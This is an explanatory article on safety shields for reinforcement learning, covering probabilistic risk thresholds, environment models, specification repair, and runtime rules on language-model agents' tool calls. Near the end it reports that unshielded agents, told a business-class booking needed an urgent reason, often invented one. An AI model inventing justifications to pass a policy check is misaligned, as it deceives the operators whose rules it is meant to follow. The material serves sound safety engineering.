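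Könighofer and colleagues tested this on a two-player version of the game Snake. A snake wins by eating all its apples first or by cutting off the other snake. At each crossing, the shield estimates how likely each corridor is to end in a collision and blocks those above a threshold, normally 1%. The agent was a deep Q-network with rewards that encouraged it to cut off its opponent, which requires getting dangerously close. Some of the shields also gave it a penalty of 100 points for every blocked action. After training, each agent played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the 1% shield:

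| Shield during training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 870 | 913 |
| 1% threshold, no penalty | 698 | 906 |
| 1% threshold, penalty | 776 | 919 |
| 50% threshold, penalty | 741 | 925 |

The objection is correct for this game. When the shield was removed, the agent trained with a shield but without penalties won 208 fewer games, compared with 43 fewer for the agent trained without a shield. Penalties for blocked actions recovered only part of the loss. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that such a penalty comes too early to teach the agent clearly, because it punishes an action that might lead to a collision several moves later, whereas an unshielded agent is punished for the move that causes the collision.

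With the shield in place, however, all four agents did about equally well, and none lost a game through a collision. So dependence on the shield affects performance only once the shield is removed.

Removing the shield gradually can reduce the dependence. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) proposes applying the shield at each step with a probability that decreases over time, because an agent that loses its shield all at once has come to rely on it too much and still has to learn to avoid some unsafe actions. The agent then occasionally takes an unsafe action and receives the negative reward. This gives up the safety guarantee during training, so it suits a simulator but not a real tank.

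Adding a shield only after training also has a drawback. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), agents trained with a shield performed better than agents that received one afterwards. Those trained with a shield learned a nearly optimal strategy for acting under it, while the others might have learned an unsafe strategy that the shield kept interrupting. The Snake results don't show this drawback, since the agent trained without a shield won 913 games when given one. That agent had already learned from its losses to avoid most collisions, so the shield probably had little to correct.

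Alshiekh and colleagues define safe reinforcement learning as learning an optimal policy while satisfying the specification during both learning and execution, and they keep the shield active after training under both reward options. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) also treats the shield as permanent and measures performance by the return of the agent and shield together. Könighofer and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on whether or not the agent trained with one. Even their agent trained without a shield won 43 more games with the shield on than with it off.

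Keeping the shield on doesn't entirely remove the dependence, because the shield can stop protecting the tank even while it is on. If the water level changes in a way that the environment model rules out, the shield enters its paradise state and allows every action from then on. An agent trained under that shield may then open the valve at 94 liters for the first time.

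## Shields that allow a stated level of risk

Suppose the tank's valve sticks one time in a thousand when the controller tries to close it, and the controller has to try again a second later. In a safety game, the environment can make the valve stick every time, so an open valve may stay open until the tank overflows, whatever the starting level. Keeping the valve closed doesn't help either, because the outflow can drain the tank. The winning region is therefore empty, and no worst-case shield exists. Yet if the controller starts closing the valve at 50 liters, the valve would have to stick about 25 times in a row before the tank overflowed.

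A *probabilistic shield* uses an MDP, which gives each such fault a probability, and blocks an action only if its risk is too high. Könighofer and colleagues consider it too optimistic to leave these faults out of the model, and too pessimistic to assume that they always occur.

### The risk of an action

The *risk* of an action is the probability of a later violation if the agent takes this action now and then behaves as safely as possible. Let v(*s*, *k*) be the lowest probability, over all policies, of reaching an unsafe state from *s* within *k* steps. For a horizon of *h* steps,

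```
v(s, k)     =  1                                       if s is unsafe
               0                                       if s is safe and k = 0
               min over a of Σ P(s, a, s') · v(s', k − 1)    otherwise

risk(s, a)  =  Σ P(s, a, s') · v(s', h − 1)
```

where the sums run over all next states *s'*. The shield compares the risk with a threshold θ:

```
allowed(s)  =  { a : risk(s, a) ≤ θ }                  if this set is not empty
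               { a : risk(s, a) is the lowest in s }   otherwise
```

The second line is a fallback for states in which every action is too risky. The agent still has to act, so the shield allows only the least risky actions.

For the tank, suppose that the valve works properly and that in each second it is open, the level rises by 0, 1 or 2 liters with equal probability. A valve that opens must stay open for three seconds, so the risk of opening it is the probability that three rises bring the level to 100:

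| Level when the valve opens | 93 | 94 | 95 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0 | 1/27 (3.7%) | 4/27 (14.8%) | 10/27 (37%) |

The worst-case shield allows opening only up to 93 liters, whereas a shield with a 5% threshold also allows it at 94. If the level then rises by 2 liters twice, it reaches 98 with one second left. Staying open then has a risk of one third, and closing is certain to break the valve rule. Neither action meets the 5% threshold, so the fallback keeps the valve open.

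Engineers usually state the property in *probabilistic computation tree logic* (PCTL), which can express the probability that a temporal formula holds. The query `Pmin=? [ F<=15 "unsafe" ]` returns the lowest probability, over all policies, of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps. For a rule that needs memory, such as the valve rule, the model is the product of the MDP and the rule's automaton, as in the safety game.

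The horizon matters more here than in a worst-case shield. If a fault has even a tiny probability at every step, it will almost certainly happen in an endless run. Without a time limit, every action of the controller with the sticking valve could have a risk of 100%. Könighofer and colleagues suggest matching the horizon to the length of the mission, the battery life or the duration of a safety procedure.

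### The first probabilistic shields

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, used a relative test instead of a fixed threshold. Their shield compares each action with the safest one available and blocks it if

```
factor · risk(s, a)  >  lowest risk in s
```

With a factor of 0.5, the relative test allows an action that is at most twice as risky as the safest one. It always allows at least one action, so it needs no fallback. But if the safest action has a 40% risk, the shield also allows an action with an 80% risk, and if the safest action has no risk, the shield blocks every action that has some. This blocking occurred in the experiments in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026), where the relative test never allowed a risky choice and the shield behaved like a worst-case shield.

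Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on Pac-Man with a ten-step horizon. They first learned how the ghosts move from observations in small mazes, then computed the probability of being caught. The table shows the share of games won during 300 training episodes:

| Ghosts | Without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 84% |
| 2 | 4% | 40% |
| 3 | 1% | 7% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% |

The mazes also grew with the number of ghosts. Jansen and colleagues attribute the poor results with three or four ghosts to the short horizon, since ten steps are too few to avoid being encircled. The shield still raised the average score with four ghosts from −129 to 340, because Pac-Man survived longer.

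### TempestPy

Using such a shield used to require a lot of programming. Tempest, a tool that computes probabilistic shields, produced a table that users had to read into their own training code. Stefan Pranger and Bettina Könighofer built the Python library TempestPy to remove this step, and describe it in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*. The user supplies

- a model of the environment in PRISM, a language for probabilistic models,
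- a safety property, such as the PCTL query above,
- a risk threshold,
- a function that translates each observation into a state of the model.

TempestPy computes the risk of every action in every state once, before training, and stores the results, so the user can derive shields with different thresholds from the same values. The computation has to be *sound*, meaning that its error has a known bound. Ordinary value iteration, which applies the formula for v repeatedly, approaches the risk from below, so stopping too early can make a dangerous action look safe.

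During training, a *wrapper* between the agent and the environment translates each observation into a model state, looks up the risks and gives the agent an action mask. The learning algorithm must support action masks. An alternative wrapper provides a post-posed shield, which replaces a risky action after the agent has chosen it. The user chooses the replacement, for example braking, the least risky action, or the safe action that the agent values most.

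The model can also be a *stochastic game*, in which some events are random and other players choose their actions. The risk is then the lowest probability of a violation that the agent can guarantee whatever its opponents do. The property also specifies which players the shield protects.

Writing the model is still difficult, so Pranger and Könighofer also provide MiniGridSafe, a collection of grid worlds based on the MiniGrid library. It adds slippery tiles, actions that may repeat by accident, and other moving characters. MiniGridSafe generates the PRISM model automatically, and the user doesn't have to write a translation function.

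Their two experiments compare agents trained with PPO, with and without a shield, and average the results over five runs.

The first is the lava task from the previous section, in which the unshielded agent never stopped falling in. On slippery tiles, the agent slips north or south, depending on the tile, with a probability of 0.1. It receives 1 point for reaching the goal. With shields at thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the agent earned high rewards early in training and fell in only a few times. The threshold determines how far from the lava the shield keeps the agent.

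In the second experiment, an adversary patrols the grid, and the threshold is 0. The agent gains 1 point at the goal, loses 1 if the adversary catches it and loses 0.01 per step. With the shield, the agent quickly learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided the adversary. Without the shield, its reward stayed low and it kept getting caught. A zero threshold against a worst-case opponent amounts to the older safety game, so only the lava experiment tests a shield that accepts some risk.

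In both experiments, MiniGridSafe derives the shield's model from the environment itself, an advantage that real applications rarely offer. The experiments show that the software works and that knowing the dangers in advance helps an agent, but they do not show how well the shield works when its probabilities are wrong.

### What the threshold promises

Suppose one action has a 1% chance of causing a violation and otherwise leaves the agent in the same state, while a second action carries no risk. The definition assumes that after taking the first action, the agent will always take the second. The risk of the first action is therefore 0.01, and a shield with a threshold of 0.01 allows it. If no violation occurs, the agent is in the same state at the next step, so the shield allows the action again. After 100 uses, the probability of a violation is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

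The shield made no error in the 100 decisions. The threshold limits the risk of a single decision, assuming the agent behaves as safely as possible afterward, but the agent doesn't have to behave that way. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* claims that its shields provably enforce the threshold, which is true only in this narrower sense.

Jansen and colleagues acknowledged that a sequence of bad choices could violate the property with high probability. They considered a stricter test that assumes the worst choices after each action, but this may leave the agent with no allowed action. Recent shields have the same weakness. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that its test ignores past risk. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that its shield has no memory, so an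 agent may reach a state where the guarantee no longer holds. In such a state, both shields allow any action within a chosen margin of the safest one.

### Limiting the risk of a whole run

If the number of decisions is known, a lower threshold can keep the total risk within a limit. When risk is measured over the whole remaining run, each allowed action raises the lowest achievable probability of a violation by at most the threshold. With a threshold of 0.01%, an agent that starts in a state with no unavoidable risk can therefore make 100 decisions with a total risk of at most 1%. But this shield would never allow an action with a 1% risk, even though taking it once would be within the limit.

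A shield that remembers past decisions could allow the action once and block it afterwards. However, Heck and colleagues prove that even a shield with perfect memory cannot always limit total risk while leaving safe agents unrestricted. In their example, the agent has an equal chance of ending up in either of two rooms. Each room has a harmless action and one that always causes a violation, and the limit on total risk is 50%.

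An agent that would take the harmful action in only one of the two rooms meets the limit, but an agent that would take it in both has a violation probability of 100%. The shield observes only the room that the agent has reached. If it allows the harmful action in both rooms, it doesn't stop the agent that would take the action in both. If it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with an agent that meets the limit.

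Heck and colleagues therefore allow the agent less freedom. Their shield first allows only the safest actions, then adds choices one at a time, each for a particular history. Before each addition, it computes the total risk of the riskiest agent it would then allow and rejects the addition if that risk exceeds the limit. In the example, it could add the harmful action in the first room but would then have to reject it in the second. The order of the additions therefore affects which agents the shield restricts.

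The choices can come from a log of earlier runs (*offline*) or from the current agent's own proposals (*online*). An online shield may change only between episodes, because the guarantee fails if it changes during one. The following results are for agents that maximize their reward without regard to safety, in a drone delivery task and in a task where a system has to serve as many requests as possible before its battery runs out:

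| Shield | Drone (limit 20%): violations | Drone: actions allowed | Battery (limit 5%): violations | Battery: actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | 0% | 21% | 0% | 77% |
| Per-decision | 24% | 100% | 48% | 100% |
| Online | 16% | 54% | 5% | 84% |
| Offline | 20% | 66% | 5% | 85% |

The per-decision shield, which compares each action with the safest one using a fixed margin, blocked nothing in either task and exceeded both limits. The new shields stayed within the limits and were less restrictive than the worst-case shield. This advantage nearly disappears when the limit is strict. With a limit of 1% on the drone task, the offline shield allowed 21.8% of the actions, compared with 20.7% for the worst-case shield.

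The bookkeeping also takes time and memory. In the drone task, the simulator processed about 700 decisions per second with the online shield and 2,700 with the worst-case shield. The online shield needed about 430 megabytes of additional memory, while the worst-case shield needed less than 2. In most tasks, an offline shield nearly reached its final permissiveness after about 40,000 additions.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* limits total risk in another way, by adding a risk budget to the agent's state. With each action, the agent also chooses how much budget it will have in each possible next state. The average of these budgets, weighted by the states' probabilities, must not exceed the current budget. No state's budget may be smaller than the lowest risk achievable from that state, so an unsafe state requires a budget of 100%.

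If the agent with the 1% action starts with a budget of 5% and the first use causes no violation, the remaining budget is (0.05 − 0.01) / 0.99, or about 4.04%. After five uses without a violation, it is about 0.1%, which is too little to take the action a sixth time with probability 1. In the two-room example, the agent has to divide its budget before it knows which room it will enter, and this division gives the shield the information it otherwise lacks.

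The method guarantees that the limit holds for the whole run, during training and afterwards, and the best policy under the shield is as good as any policy that respects the limit. In the experiments, its agents clearly outperformed agents trained with two constrained-learning methods, including a Lagrangian one. However, the method enlarges the set of states and actions, which can slow learning. An engineer can't simply attach the shield to a finished controller, because the controller would have to divide the budget as well as choose actions. Like the shields of Heck and colleagues, the method needs the correct probabilities of everything that affects safety.

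## The environment model a shield depends on

A worst-case shield needs no probabilities, but its correctness proof holds only if the model includes every response the real environment can make. Including responses that never occur makes the shield stricter but not less safe, so an engineer who doesn't know the exact flow rates can use generous limits on them. As Alshiekh and colleagues point out, the model can be finite even if the real environment has infinitely many states or the engineer knows it only approximately.

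### What to include

The model needs only the features that affect safety. The tank's model leaves out the heater, water temperature and energy use, even though the agent is trying to learn about energy use. The amount of computation needed to build the shield doesn't depend on the omitted features, however complicated they are.

Deciding what affects safety requires knowledge of the physical system. Suppose a protective device adds cold water whenever the heater gets too hot. The temperature then affects the water level, so a model that omits temperature would leave out the device's possible response.

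The engineer also has to choose how finely to divide each feature. The tank's model uses bands one liter wide. With bands ten liters wide, the game would have 62 states instead of 602, but the shield would be much stricter. A level of 69.5 liters can rise past 70 within a second, so the coarser model must allow a move to the next band in every second that the valve is open. It doesn't record that crossing a whole band takes at least five seconds, so the level in the model could climb three bands in three seconds, and the shield would prevent the valve from opening at 70 liters or more.

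### From sensor readings to labels

An *observer function* turns each state of the environment into a label, such as "level between 93 and 94". In a real plant, it consists of the sensors and the program that interprets their readings. If *f* is the observer function, the model is valid under the following condition:

```
For every trace s₀ a₀ s₁ a₁ ... that the environment can produce,
the model accepts (f(s₀), a₀) (f(s₁), a₁) ...
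```

A shield often needs finer labels than a monitor. The tank's specification automaton distinguishes only three levels (too low, acceptable and too high), but the environment model distinguishes 100 because the shield has to detect danger several seconds ahead.

This makes the shield more sensitive to measurement errors. Suppose the valve is closed at a true level of 94 liters, but the sensor shows 93. The monitor's label is "acceptable" either way. The shield, however, now allows the agent to open the valve. If the inflow is at its maximum and there is no outflow, the tank overflows:

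| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True level | 94 | 96 | 98 | 100 |
| Reading, wrong once | 93 | 96 | 98 | 100 |
| Reading, always 1 liter low | 93 | 95 | 97 | 99 |

If the sensor is wrong only once, the readings rise by 3 liters in the first second. The model rules this out, so the rise is a sign that something is wrong, and the monitor reports the overflow at second 3. If the sensor is always 1 liter low, every reading fits the model, so the shield does not intervene. The monitor still reports "undecided" while the tank overflows.

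The correctness proof has the same limitation. It shows that the sequence of labels satisfies the specification, so it guarantees something about the water only if the labels are correct.

Errors can also cause false alarms. If the sensor shows 100 once while the tank is half full, the monitor reports "violated" permanently. The same reading falls outside the shield's model, so the shield's protection ends even though nothing has happened to the tank.

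If the engineer knows that the sensor is accurate to within 1 liter, the shield can treat a reading of 92 as a true level of up to 93 and block the valve from opening above that reading. Such a margin is harder to find when, for example, a language model decides whether an email is confidential. In their Seaquest experiment, Alshiekh and colleagues took the shield's inputs directly from the simulator, so they didn't test how well a shield works when labels are wrong.

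### When the environment leaves the model

Now suppose the sensor works but a faulty pressure regulator lets in 3 liters per second. The agent opens the valve at 93 liters, and nobody draws water. The level reaches 96 after one second, 99 after two and 102 after three.

The model allows a rise of at most 2 liters per second, and the first rise exceeds that limit. The shield then enters its paradise state, where it allows every action, so its guarantee ends two seconds before the overflow.

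The game has to count an environment move that violates the model as a win for the system. If it counted as a loss, the environment could win from any state by making an impossible move, such as raising the level from 50 to 100 liters in one second. The system would then have no winning states, so no shield would exist.

The proof does show that if play starts in a winning state, the labels can violate the specification only after they contradict the model or in the same step. An engineer could use that contradiction to trigger an alarm or an emergency controller. In this example, closing the valve at 96 liters would break the valve rule but prevent the overflow. The shield permits that action in its paradise state but does not make the agent take it.

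### Repairing the specification during operation

*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) uses such contradictions to update the shield. Its specifications are in GR(1), a fragment of LTL that separates *assumptions* about the environment from *guarantees* about the system. The system has to meet the guarantees only if the assumptions hold. Synthesis takes much less computation for GR(1) than for full LTL.

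One of their examples is a pump that removes water from a mine:

```
Guarantees:    G(highwater → X pump)
               G(methane → X ¬pump)

Assumptions:   G((Y pump ∧ pump) → X ¬highwater)
               G(¬highwater ∨ ¬methane)
```

The pump must run after high water and must be off after methane, because it could ignite the gas. The engineer assumes that two consecutive steps of pumping clear the high water, and that high water and methane never occur together. If they do occur together, the guarantees require the pump to be both on and off at the next step.

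The repair has four steps.

1. An *environment checker* compares each step with the assumptions. If one is broken, the system pauses the agent's normal operation.
2. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they allow what has happened. It uses *inductive logic programming*, which searches for logical rules that fit given examples.
3. A synthesis tool checks whether the system can still meet the guarantees under the weaker assumptions. If it can, the tool computes a new shield.
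4. If it can't, the tool produces a *counter-strategy*, a way for the environment to force a violation. The learning program uses it to weaken the guarantees, trying smaller changes first, until the system can meet them.

For the mine, the repair removes the assumption that high water and methane never coincide. It also changes the first guarantee to G((*highwater* ∧ ¬*methane*) → X *pump*), so the pump no longer has to run when there is methane. Weakening the methane rule instead would also have resolved the conflict, but could have led to an explosion. Georgescu and colleagues choose to weaken the first guarantee because they assume that pumping after methane is highly dangerous, which does not follow from the formulas.

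They trained agents for 200,000 steps in a simulated mine where the original assumptions held, then tested them in one where high water and methane could coincide. The reward penalizes high water, switching the pump, and pumping, which costs more when electricity is expensive. The table shows the test results:

| Controller | Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, original specification | −821 | 0% |
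| Fixed controller, repaired specification | −1,018 | 100% |
| Deep Q-network without a shield | −672 | 0% |
| Deep Q-network with the original shield | −747 | 0% |
| Deep Q-network with the repairing shield | −765 | 100% |
| Lagrangian agent | −691 | 1% |

The original shield enforced both guarantees where it could, and when they conflicted it let the agent decide. Its agent spent about 99% of the test in the winning region but still failed, because it pumped despite the methane. The Lagrangian agent satisfied the rules during training but not under the new conditions. The repairing shield let its agent earn more than the fixed controller with the repaired specification, which followed the same strategy regardless of electricity prices.

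The success rates refer to the repaired rules. This is a reasonable standard because no controller can satisfy the original rules when high water and methane coincide. However, a 100% success rate doesn't mean the operator got everything in the original specification.

Some assumptions cannot trigger a repair. In an extended version of the example, the system must also eventually clear any high water. This requires assuming that methane keeps disappearing for at least two consecutive steps. No finite observation can refute this assumption, so the checker can only warn when methane has persisted for a long time.

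The second experiment uses Seaquest. In the original model, a submerged submarine loses one unit of oxygen per step, from a maximum of 64. In the test, the loss doubles once the oxygen reaches 48. The repair keeps the rule that the submarine must not run out of oxygen, but drops the goals of rescuing divers at the two deepest of four levels.

With the original shield, the agent ran out of oxygen in every test and earned no reward. With the repairing shield, it never ran out and earned an average reward of 59. With a shield computed in advance from the repaired specification, it was equally safe and earned 76, although the difference in reward is small compared with the variation between runs. The Lagrangian agent was also safe in this test, but its very cautious policy earned only 22.

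This test of the repair method was easier than it appears, because the designers had anticipated the fault. The full specification already includes a variable for faster oxygen loss and a rule for what happens when that variable is on. For each oxygen level, it also has a separate assumption that the faster loss doesn't start there. The repair removed the assumption for the level where the faster loss did start. A fault involving something missing from the specification would have been harder to repair.

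A repair can also come too late. In the tank with the faulty regulator, when the level reaches 96 liters, the valve has to stay open for another two seconds. Once the model allows a rise of 3 liters per second, no action is certain to satisfy both the valve rule and the level limit. The repair would have to give up one of them, and the engineer would probably prefer that the valve close early. Water also keeps flowing while the program searches for a repair, and Georgescu and colleagues acknowledge that the search can become a bottleneck if specifications are large or repairs are frequent.

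### How the number of states grows

Each added feature multiplies the size of the model by the number of values that feature can take. The tank game has 600 combinations of valve state and water level, and adding temperature, divided into 50 bands, would raise that to 30,000. Without temperature, a game with two tanks would have 360,000 combinations, and a game with three would have 216 million.

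The Seaquest specification tracks 64 oxygen values, 24 depths, whether there is a diver at each of four levels, and three other true-or-false facts. These allow nearly 200,000 combinations, although many never occur. The specification leaves out the enemies and most of what appears on the screen.

Tempest, the synthesis tool behind TempestPy, lists every state individually. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that this restricts it to small state spaces and names *symbolic* model checking as the next step. Symbolic methods represent sets of states instead of individual ones. For example, the condition "valve in C0 and level below 94" describes 94 states. This saves a lot of memory if the important sets have short descriptions, but the descriptions of irregular sets can still be very large.

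### Rules over numbers

A further option is to avoid dividing numerical values into bands. Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, allow formulas to contain comparisons between numbers, such as *y* ≤ *x*, in place of true-or-false labels. In their example, the environment chooses an integer *x* at each step and the controller responds with an integer *y*:

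```
G( (x < 10 → X(y > 9)) ∧ (x ≥ 10 → y ≤ x) )
```

So if *x* is below 10, the next *y* must be above 9, and if *x* is at least 10, the current *y* must not exceed it. Here is one run, in which the shield changes only the last output:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 15 | 15 | 7 | 5 | 10 |
| Controller's *y* | 6 | 5 | 13 | 16 | 11 |
| Shield's *y* | 6 | 5 | 13 | 16 | 10 |

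At step 5, *y* must be above 9 because the previous *x* was 5, and at most 10 because the current *x* is 10. The only integer that satisfies both is 10.

The shield can't list all integers, so the method groups values of *x* by which combinations of true and false comparisons the controller can still produce. For example, if *x* is 9, no *y* can be both at most 9 and greater than *x*, but if *x* is 8, *y* = 9 works. In this formula, the integers fall into three groups: up to 8, exactly 9, and 10 or more. The grouping gives an ordinary LTL formula with a finite game. While the system runs, the shield determines which group the current *x* is in, finds a safe combination of comparisons, and uses a solver to find a *y* that produces it.

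The method handles unlimited data without bands, but it works only for kinds of arithmetic in which an algorithm can decide certain formulas with "there exists" and "for all". A correction also requires a solver call during operation. To save time, an engineer can merge some groups and treat 8 like 9, but the shield then blocks some safe outputs.

Rodríguez and colleagues offer two designs. The first computes the full winning region and accepts every combination of comparisons that the region permits. The second computes a single controller and accepts only outputs that match that controller's comparisons. The second design takes less time to compute but corrects more outputs unnecessarily.

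In this logic, each comparison uses the values from a single step. The tank's flow model relates the level now to the level a second later, so the logic can't express it directly. The method is therefore better suited to rules about numerical inputs and outputs than to physical models like the tank's.

### Other ways to limit the model

Researchers have also developed shields for *hybrid systems*, which combine continuous change with discrete switching, as the tank does. Dividing the continuous quantities into bands can turn such a system into a finite game. Narrower bands make the game more precise but also larger. Halving their width doubles the number of states if the system has one continuous quantity and multiplies it by eight if it has three.

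*Compositional* shielding splits a system with several agents into parts and builds a shield for each. For two tanks, the separate games have about 1,200 states in total, while the joint game has over 360,000. If the tanks share a supply pipe, each shield depends on an assumption about how the other tank uses the pipe, and the other tank's shield must guarantee that the assumption holds. A rule that the tanks take turns would meet this need, but it also prevents both valves from being open together when that would be safe.

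*Partial observability* means that the agent can't determine the exact state from its observations, as with the inaccurate water sensor. A shield can handle this by tracking every state that is still possible and allowing only actions that are safe in all of them. This makes the shield stricter and can greatly increase the memory it needs, since 600 states have 2⁶⁰⁰ subsets, though only a few of these may occur in practice.

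*Model predictive shielding* plans during operation, so it doesn't have to compute an answer for every state in advance. Before opening the valve at 90 liters, it could check that the level will be at most 96 after three seconds and that the valve can then close. It still needs a model, and the calculation has to finish before the next action is due. A shield that relies on a fixed backup policy for emergencies may interrupt the task more than necessary. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* cites a version that replaces the backup policy with a planner that considers both safety and task progress.

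Verification-guided shielding analyzes a trained neural network to find the regions where it may act unsafely, and turns the shield on only there. If the analysis proves that the network never opens the valve above 80 liters, the shield needn't check for unsafe openings in that region. This reduces the work during operation. But further training can change the network's behavior, so the engineer would have to repeat the analysis afterward.

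### Modeling as the main obstacle

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* attributes the limited use of shields so far mainly to a lack of convenient software. It describes the model as the remaining requirement now that TempestPy is available, and calls building a faithful one "a formidable challenge". An engineer has to know the modeling language and decide which details are irrelevant to safety. Alshiekh and colleagues also describe the need for a model as the main downside of their method. They consider it unavoidable because, if an action's safety depends on the state of the environment, the shield needs some information about that dependence.

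The evidence supports this view for small systems. Computing the early shields took only a few seconds. By contrast, the Seaquest specification of Georgescu and colleagues lists 17 groups of assumptions for three groups of guarantees. The assumptions cover how the submarine moves, when it can move, how its oxygen is used up and refilled, and when divers appear and disappear. Seaquest is a simple video game, and a chemical plant would need far more assumptions.

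Neither Alshiekh and colleagues nor *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* measured how long engineers take to build a model. Their experiments often avoided the problem because the first grid worlds had precise models and MiniGridSafe generates its models automatically. The claim that modeling is the main obstacle therefore rests largely on the experience of people who build shields.

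For large systems, computation is also an obstacle. Much of the difficulty of modeling is leaving out enough detail for the synthesis to finish while keeping everything that could cause a violation. A tool that could handle billions of states would let the engineer include any feature that might be relevant, but the engineer would still have to know how that feature behaves.

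## Temporal rules on the tool calls of language-model agents

A language-model agent carries out a task by calling software tools, for example to look up an order, issue a refund or run a shell command. The model writes each call as text, a program executes it, and the result becomes part of the model's next input. The trace is the list of these calls with their arguments and results. Typical rules constrain the order of calls ("verify the customer's identity before issuing a refund") or the data in them ("refund only to the original payment method").

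Engineers seldom have a model of what the tools will return, since a search or a database query can return almost any text. The tank's shield needed a model because water keeps flowing whatever the shield does. A refund, however, happens only if the agent calls the refund tool, so a program between the agent and its tools can prevent the refund by refusing the call. Such a program can enforce any rule that only a call can break, without predicting what the tools will return.

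### The refund rule as an automaton

Let *refund* be true when the agent calls the refund tool, and *verified* when an identity check succeeds. The rule is ¬*refund* W *verified*, using the "weak until" from the traffic-light example: no refund before a successful check, and none at all if no check ever succeeds. It compiles into two live states and an error state:

| State | Refund call | Successful check | Anything else |
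|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | Error | Unlocked | Locked |
| Unlocked | Unlocked | Unlocked | Unlocked |

In the safety game, only a refund call can lead to the error state, and the shield can refuse that call. Both live states are therefore winning whatever the tools return, and the shield blocks only refund calls made in *Locked*.

This version has a flaw, because one customer's identity check would unlock refunds for everybody. The rule has to hold separately for each order *o*, as ¬*refund*(*o*) W *verified*(*o*), where *verified*(*o*) means that the owner of the order has passed the check. Nobody can list all future orders in advance. Instead, the program starts a new copy of the automaton when an order number first appears, and replays the earlier entries through it. Suppose Ana owns order 17 and Ben owns order 18:

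| Step | Call | Result | Order 17 | Order 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | refund order 17 | blocked | Locked | Locked |
| 2 | verify Ana, misspelled email | not found | Locked | Locked |
| 3 | verify Ana, correct email | success | Unlocked | Locked |
| 4 | refund order 17 | paid | Unlocked | Locked |
| 5 | refund order 18 | blocked | Unlocked | Locked |

Step 2 changes nothing because the label depends on the result of the call. Steps 4 and 5 differ only in the order number, so a checker needs the history to treat them differently.

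An agent that does nothing also satisfies this rule. If Ana is entitled to her money, a second rule can require that a refund eventually succeeds. Agent runs are finite, so this rule is interpreted as in finite-trace LTL and fails if the run ends before a refund succeeds. A shield can prevent the agent from finishing, but it can't make the refund tool succeed.

### Checking a call against the history

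The simplest guardrails test one proposed call at a time, for example by rejecting every refund above a fixed amount. AgentSpec, a rule language by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, pairs a trigger with a condition and a response, such as rejecting the call. Its conditions mostly concern the current call, but some refer to earlier ones. In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) tested an AgentSpec rule that correctly blocked a software installation until an earlier check had returned a result. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* that such rule engines require engineers to write the code for conditions on earlier calls again for each application, which makes the rules hard to audit and reuse.

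Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, put the history into the rule language itself. Their system, VIGIL, enforces the written instructions that come with third-party agent skills, which are packages of tools and scripts. A policy consists of statements in a few fixed forms, such as absence ("never"), precedence ("only after") and response ("must be followed by"). If each refund call names the customer, the refund rule is

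```
prec( refund ∧ (customer = x),  verify ∧ success ∧ (customer = x) )
```

The shared variable *x* ensures that the check and the refund concern the same customer. VIGIL converts the trace, including the proposed call, into a list of facts. It then expands the statement into one condition per event, requiring that if the event is a refund, some earlier event is a successful check of the same customer. It sends the facts and conditions in a single query to a solver for *satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT), which decides whether a formula about strings, numbers and other data can be true. At step 5 of the example, both earlier checks concern Ana, so the facts contradict the condition on Ben's refund. The solver also returns a smallest set of conditions that contradicts the facts, which identifies the call to block.

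The facts determine whether each condition holds, so an ordinary program could evaluate the conditions too. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which gives the solver a harder problem. Developers write rules with predicates such as *Before*, *After* and *Forall*, and Agent-C translates them into first-order logic. It then checks whether the trace so far, extended by the proposed call, has any continuation that satisfies all the rules. If no such continuation exists, Agent-C rejects the call. A three-valued monitor reports "violated" under the same condition, but Agent-C applies the test before the call takes effect.

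The test allows a tool call if the run could still comply with the rules under some possible future. Suppose an agent that opens a case must later close it, and may close it only after a supervisor approves. Agent-C allows the agent to open the case because the supervisor could approve. If the supervisor refuses, the agent can't finish the run without breaking the rule. A shield designed for the worst case would never let the agent open a case, which few engineers would want. Without a model of how supervisors decide, there are few options between these two extremes.

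### What the agent does after a refusal

An agent whose call is blocked still has to work out what to do instead. Anand and colleagues asked agents to book a business-class flight that the company's travel manual did not permit. AgentSpec blocked the booking in 13 of 20 runs, and in 5 runs the agent never booked any flight. When the booking tool rejected the request with a message that business class requires an urgent reason, unshielded agents often invented one.

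VIGIL leaves the next step to the software that runs the agent, which can stop the run, ask the user or return to an earlier checkpoint. Agent-C intervenes while the model is still writing. If the model's token probabilities are accessible, Agent-C discards the rejected part of the call and has the model rewrite it without processing the whole prompt again. With commercial models that don't expose these probabilities, it requests a complete new call. On retail tasks with the small model Qwen3-8B, the first method completed 42% of the tasks and the second 37%, both with perfect compliance.

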